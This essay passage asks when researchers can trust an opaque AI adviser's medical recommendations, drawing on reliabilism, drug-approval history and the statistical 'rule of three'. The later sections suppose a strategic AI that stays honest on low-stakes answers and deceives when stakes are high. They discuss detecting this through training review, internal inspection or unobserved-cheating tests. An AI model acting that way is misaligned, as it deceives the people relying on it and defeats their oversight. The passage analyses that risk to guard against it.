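Durán and Formanek call this view *computational reliabilism* and describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can check whether differently built models agree, as when one team compared two simulations of how an epidemic would spread through Italy. They can also consider the method's past successes and failures, and ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert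 opinion rather weak evidence by itself. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) extends the argument to medicine and holds that an AI's reliability can give doctors reason to trust it even if they cannot see how it works.

A high score does not always show that a process is reliable in the way needed to justify trusting it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a 2016 program that classified people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. When its designers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán still denies that the program could justify believing that anyone was a criminal. It might, for example, have picked up a difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken. He wants, as well as a good score, evidence that the designers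 used sound methods and relevant scientific knowledge.

The research group should therefore ask why its adviser would be right about this kind of treatment, as well as how often it has been right before. It should also find out whether the developer has updated the model since the tests, because an update could have changed it so much that the earlier results no longer apply.

The tests themselves may also be opaque. Durán and Formanek say that researchers must be able to give reasons for trusting each test, but admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. If one AI tests another and a third tests the tester, people still need a reason to trust the third. The chain is more convincing if it ends in something people can observe for themselves, such as whether patients recover.

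### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Drug regulators already accept evidence of this kind. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. US regulators also approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, but scientists did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. A randomized trial can show that a drug helps without explaining why, because the patients who get the drug and those who don't should otherwise be much alike.

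Doctors can test an AI's suggestion in the same way. Durán describes how researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors could test the drug without relying on the system's reasoning. In RECOVERY, a British trial of more than 8,000 hospital patients, it reduced deaths by about 13 per cent. This was an unusually favourable case because doctors had already given baricitinib to arthritis patients and knew many of its side effects. They would have no such experience with a molecule that an AI had just invented.

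Companies began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Evidence that it helped adults sleep did not show how it would affect a fetus. Decades later, doctors could use it again without knowing exactly how it worked, because they knew it caused birth defects and could keep it away from pregnant women.

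### What a clean record proves

A long record without a failure puts a limit on how often failures are likely to happen. Suppose every answer has the same chance p of being harmful, and no answer affects another. The chance that n answers in a row will all be harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a record only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

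After 3,000 harmless answers and no harmful ones, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful. This follows from the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials to give the upper limit. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because they have not yet seen a disaster. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

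The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and a perfectly safe adviser would produce the same record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, and warns that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related point about combining risks. Suppose a treatment depends on ten kinds of answer, each with a clean record of 3,000 answers. Adding the ten bounds gives a risk of 1 per cent, but if all ten rates were that high, the chance of ten clean records would be about one in ten trillion.

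An error rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but it is far too high for catastrophes. Suppose one answer in a million would cause a catastrophe, and the adviser answers ten million questions a year. It would have a 99.7 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 answers, and would then cause an average of ten catastrophes a year. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that catastrophes will happen less than once a century, people would have to use the adviser for 300 years without one.

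Testers could build a track record faster by asking millions of questions in a laboratory without acting on the answers, but they would then need another way to tell which answers would have been harmful. The group wanted a track record because it had no other way to tell.

### Where the comparison with human experts fails

The rule of three applies only to independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. An AI's answers may not meet these conditions. A strategic adviser could give 3,000 honest answers because the stakes were low, then mislead people on the next one because the stakes were high. Its past answers would then put no limit on how likely it was to lie when the stakes were high.

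A perfect record could even make people more suspicious. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an adviser is strategic and a 90 per cent chance that it is honest. A strategic adviser would be careful enough to give 3,000 harmless answers with certainty, while an honest one would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so without a harmful mistake. A clean record would raise the probability that the adviser was strategic from 10 to 18 per cent (0.10 divided by 0.55). If an honest adviser were also certain to pass, the probability would stay at 10 per cent, however long the test.

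Human experts can betray trust as well. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in England, practised for more than twenty years before his arrest in 1998, and a public inquiry identified 215 patients he had killed. Such doctors are extremely rare, and patients can reasonably expect this because they know a lot about what people usually want and what deters them. Nobody has comparable experience of what goals a very capable AI might have. Copies of one AI could also give the same lethal advice in thousands of hospitals on the same day, whereas Shipman could harm only his own patients.

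An AI's record may also come from questions unlike the one being asked. Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a similar situation, but the research group needs a treatment unlike existing ones. Three thousand harmless answers to other kinds of questions don't limit how high the error rate could be for this kind, unless there is reason to think the kinds are alike.

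Some harms take too long to appear in an adviser's track record. American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, many of them teenagers. If an adviser has been in use for three years, its record contains no evidence about a harm that takes ten years to appear. Even a harm that appears quickly may come too late to be a useful warning if people can't undo it, as with a virus that spreads by itself.

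### What would give people grounds for trust

Evidence about an adviser's aims would help most with the strategic case. Researchers could examine its training for rewards that favour deception, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or give it a chance to cheat when it seems to be unobserved. Suppose one of these inspections caught 80 per cent of strategic advisers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest ones. If an adviser passed, a 10 per cent probability that it was strategic would fall to about 2.3 per cent. Observing 3,000 harmless answers could not lower the probability that far.

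Inspecting an AI for deception would not require anyone to follow every step of its reasoning. A patient can learn that a surgeon takes bribes without learning surgery, and researchers might likewise detect an AI's intention to deceive without understanding the treatment it recommends. It is hard to know how accurate such an inspection is. Researchers could build deceptive systems on purpose and count how many the inspection caught, but a system that became deceptive by accident might hide its deception differently.

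People can also expand the use of a treatment in stages, using the rule of three to help set the size of each stage. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies this rule to side effects that a trial has not revealed. If each stage is ten times as large as the one before and no harm has appeared, the upper bound on the number of people the next stage can be expected to harm is about 30, whether it has 1,000 participants or 10,000. This bound does not cover delayed harms or harms that spread to other people.

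The group needs less trust in an AI's advice when it can reverse the steps it takes. A pill that leaves the body in two days is a safer first test of an AI's idea than a genetic change that patients would pass on to their children. A hospital could keep its old treatment in stock while it tried the new one. Suppose 3,000 relevant answers have all been harmless, and there is good evidence that the adviser isn't strategic. Acting on the next answer is then reasonable if the harm from a bad answer would be less than about 1,000 times the benefit of a good one. The pill might well meet that condition, but a self-spreading vaccine that could kill millions would not, and the group should refuse it unless someone can establish its safety without relying on the adviser's record.
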